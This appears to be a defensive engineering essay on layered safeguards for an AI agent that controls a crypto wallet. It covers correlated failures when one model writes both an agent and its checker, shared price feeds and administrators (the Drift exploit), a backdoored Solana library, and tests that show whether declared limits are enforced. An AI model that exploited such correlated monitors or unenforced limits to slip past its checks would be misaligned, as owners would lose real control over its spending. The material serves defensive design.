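*Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes software that runs agents within a fixed budget and lets a separate program decide whether their work is finished. The agent can't edit this program, but the two can still make the same mistakes, especially if one model wrote both. In a companion study by the same researchers, which the paper cites, two copies of one model worked in sequence, and both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one did. If two invoice reviewers each missed about 5% of forgeries and overlapped that much, both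 would miss about 4.7%, barely better than one reviewer alone. In that study, using a different model reduced the overlap, but changing only the vendor did not.

Layers can also depend on the same data. If the signing service and the wallet contract use one price feed, a false price can defeat both the 99% rule and the 97% rule. Two swaps could then lose nearly all of their 10,000 dollars instead of 300, raising the worst-case daily loss to about 13,000 dollars. A model that uses a simulation to review a transaction can also inherit the simulation's error, as it did in Ghosh's tests.

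A shared administrator can be worse, because one account can switch off several protections. *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit* (c4lvin, 2026) reports that Drift, an exchange on the Solana blockchain, lost about 285 million dollars this way on 1 April 2026. According to BlockSec, the attacker got two of five authorised signers to approve malicious transactions in advance and used these to take over the administrator role. The attacker then listed a new token as collateral, inflated its price, relaxed the withdrawal protections and drained the exchange's real assets. The same role controlled two separate safeguards, the price source and the withdrawal limits.

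In the company's design, the 48-hour delay protects against theft of the owner's key only if it also covers the owner's own withdrawals to new addresses. Otherwise, the thief can withdraw everything immediately without changing the rules. A second key, stored elsewhere, should be able to pause the wallet and cancel pending changes but not move money. As a further safeguard, *AESP* requires a person to authorise any change that broadens an agent's permissions, in some cases with a biometric check.

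Shared code is easier to overlook. If the interceptor and the signing service decode transactions with the same library, a bug that misreads an amount will mislead both. The library may also be malicious. The CHAINS research project at KTH, a Swedish university, describes how attackers deceived the maintainers of `@solana/web3.js`, which developers were downloading more than 350,000 times a week, and in December 2024 inserted a backdoor meant to send private keys to a remote server. A similar backdoor in the signing service could steal the agent's key regardless of the service's rules. The wallet contract would still apply its caps because it decodes each request with its own code.

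### Which test fails if somebody deletes the rule?

A limit can appear in the settings, on the owner's screen and in the logs without stopping anything. To find such limits, Bhardwaj and colleagues ask which test would fail if somebody deleted the code that enforces each one. If no test would fail, the tests don't show whether the limit works.

They began asking this after finding a defect in their own system. All 69 of its task definitions set a maximum running time. The software validated this limit, displayed it before each run and recorded it afterwards, but compared it with the elapsed time only between attempts. One task with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300 seconds in a single attempt before an unrelated default setting stopped it.

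The missing enforcement had also hidden that most of the limits were too short for real agents. In 65 of the 69 definitions, the limit was 60 seconds for up to ten attempts, or six seconds each. The tests passed because the demonstration program they used needed only 0.4 seconds per attempt. Real agents took a median of 48.3 seconds, so enforcing the declared limits would have stopped most runs during the first attempt. An owner who repairs a spending cap that never worked should compare it with past payments before switching it on.

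Bhardwaj and colleagues now measure the remaining time before each attempt and stop the agent when none is left. To check that their new tests detect the old defect, they removed the repair. A task with a 2-second limit then ran for 60.1 seconds, and the test failed.

The company could test its wallet's daily payment cap in the same way:

```
put 10,000 USDC in a test copy of the wallet
send requests straight to the wallet, signed with the agent's key

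pay an approved supplier 500 dollars, six times
    expect: all six succeed
pay the same supplier 1 dollar more
    expect: refusal, with the reason "daily cap"

delete the cap from the test copy and start again
    expect: the last payment succeeds, so the test above fails
```

The requests have to bypass the signing service, which would otherwise stop the payments at 2,000 dollars and make the last one fail even if the wallet had no cap. The test also has to check why the wallet refused the last payment, because a wallet that held only 3,000 USDC would reject it too, for lack of funds. The six successful payments rule out a wallet that refuses everything.

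A test's expected result should come from the written rule, not from the code. In another part of their system, Bhardwaj and colleagues required a time reserve to be less than half of the total, but the code allowed exactly half. The test still passed because its expected value, 30 seconds out of 60, matched the code's wrong answer.

A check can also pass because it has nothing to examine. Bhardwaj and colleagues found 47 such checks in their catalogue, including one that accepted an empty set of accounts because its totals balanced. Similarly, a rule that every transfer must go to an approved supplier will pass if the software finds no transfers in a transaction it can't decode. The company should therefore test that the signing service refuses a transaction it can't decode.

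Rules that pass these tests may still miss other errors. After Bhardwaj and colleagues repaired their checks, none of 209 deliberately damaged files got through. The same checks then accepted 14 of 60 files damaged in a new way, with their content removed but their structure kept. Somebody who didn't write the company's rules should therefore write some of its tests, and the company should rerun them all whenever it changes a rule, a library or the wallet's code.
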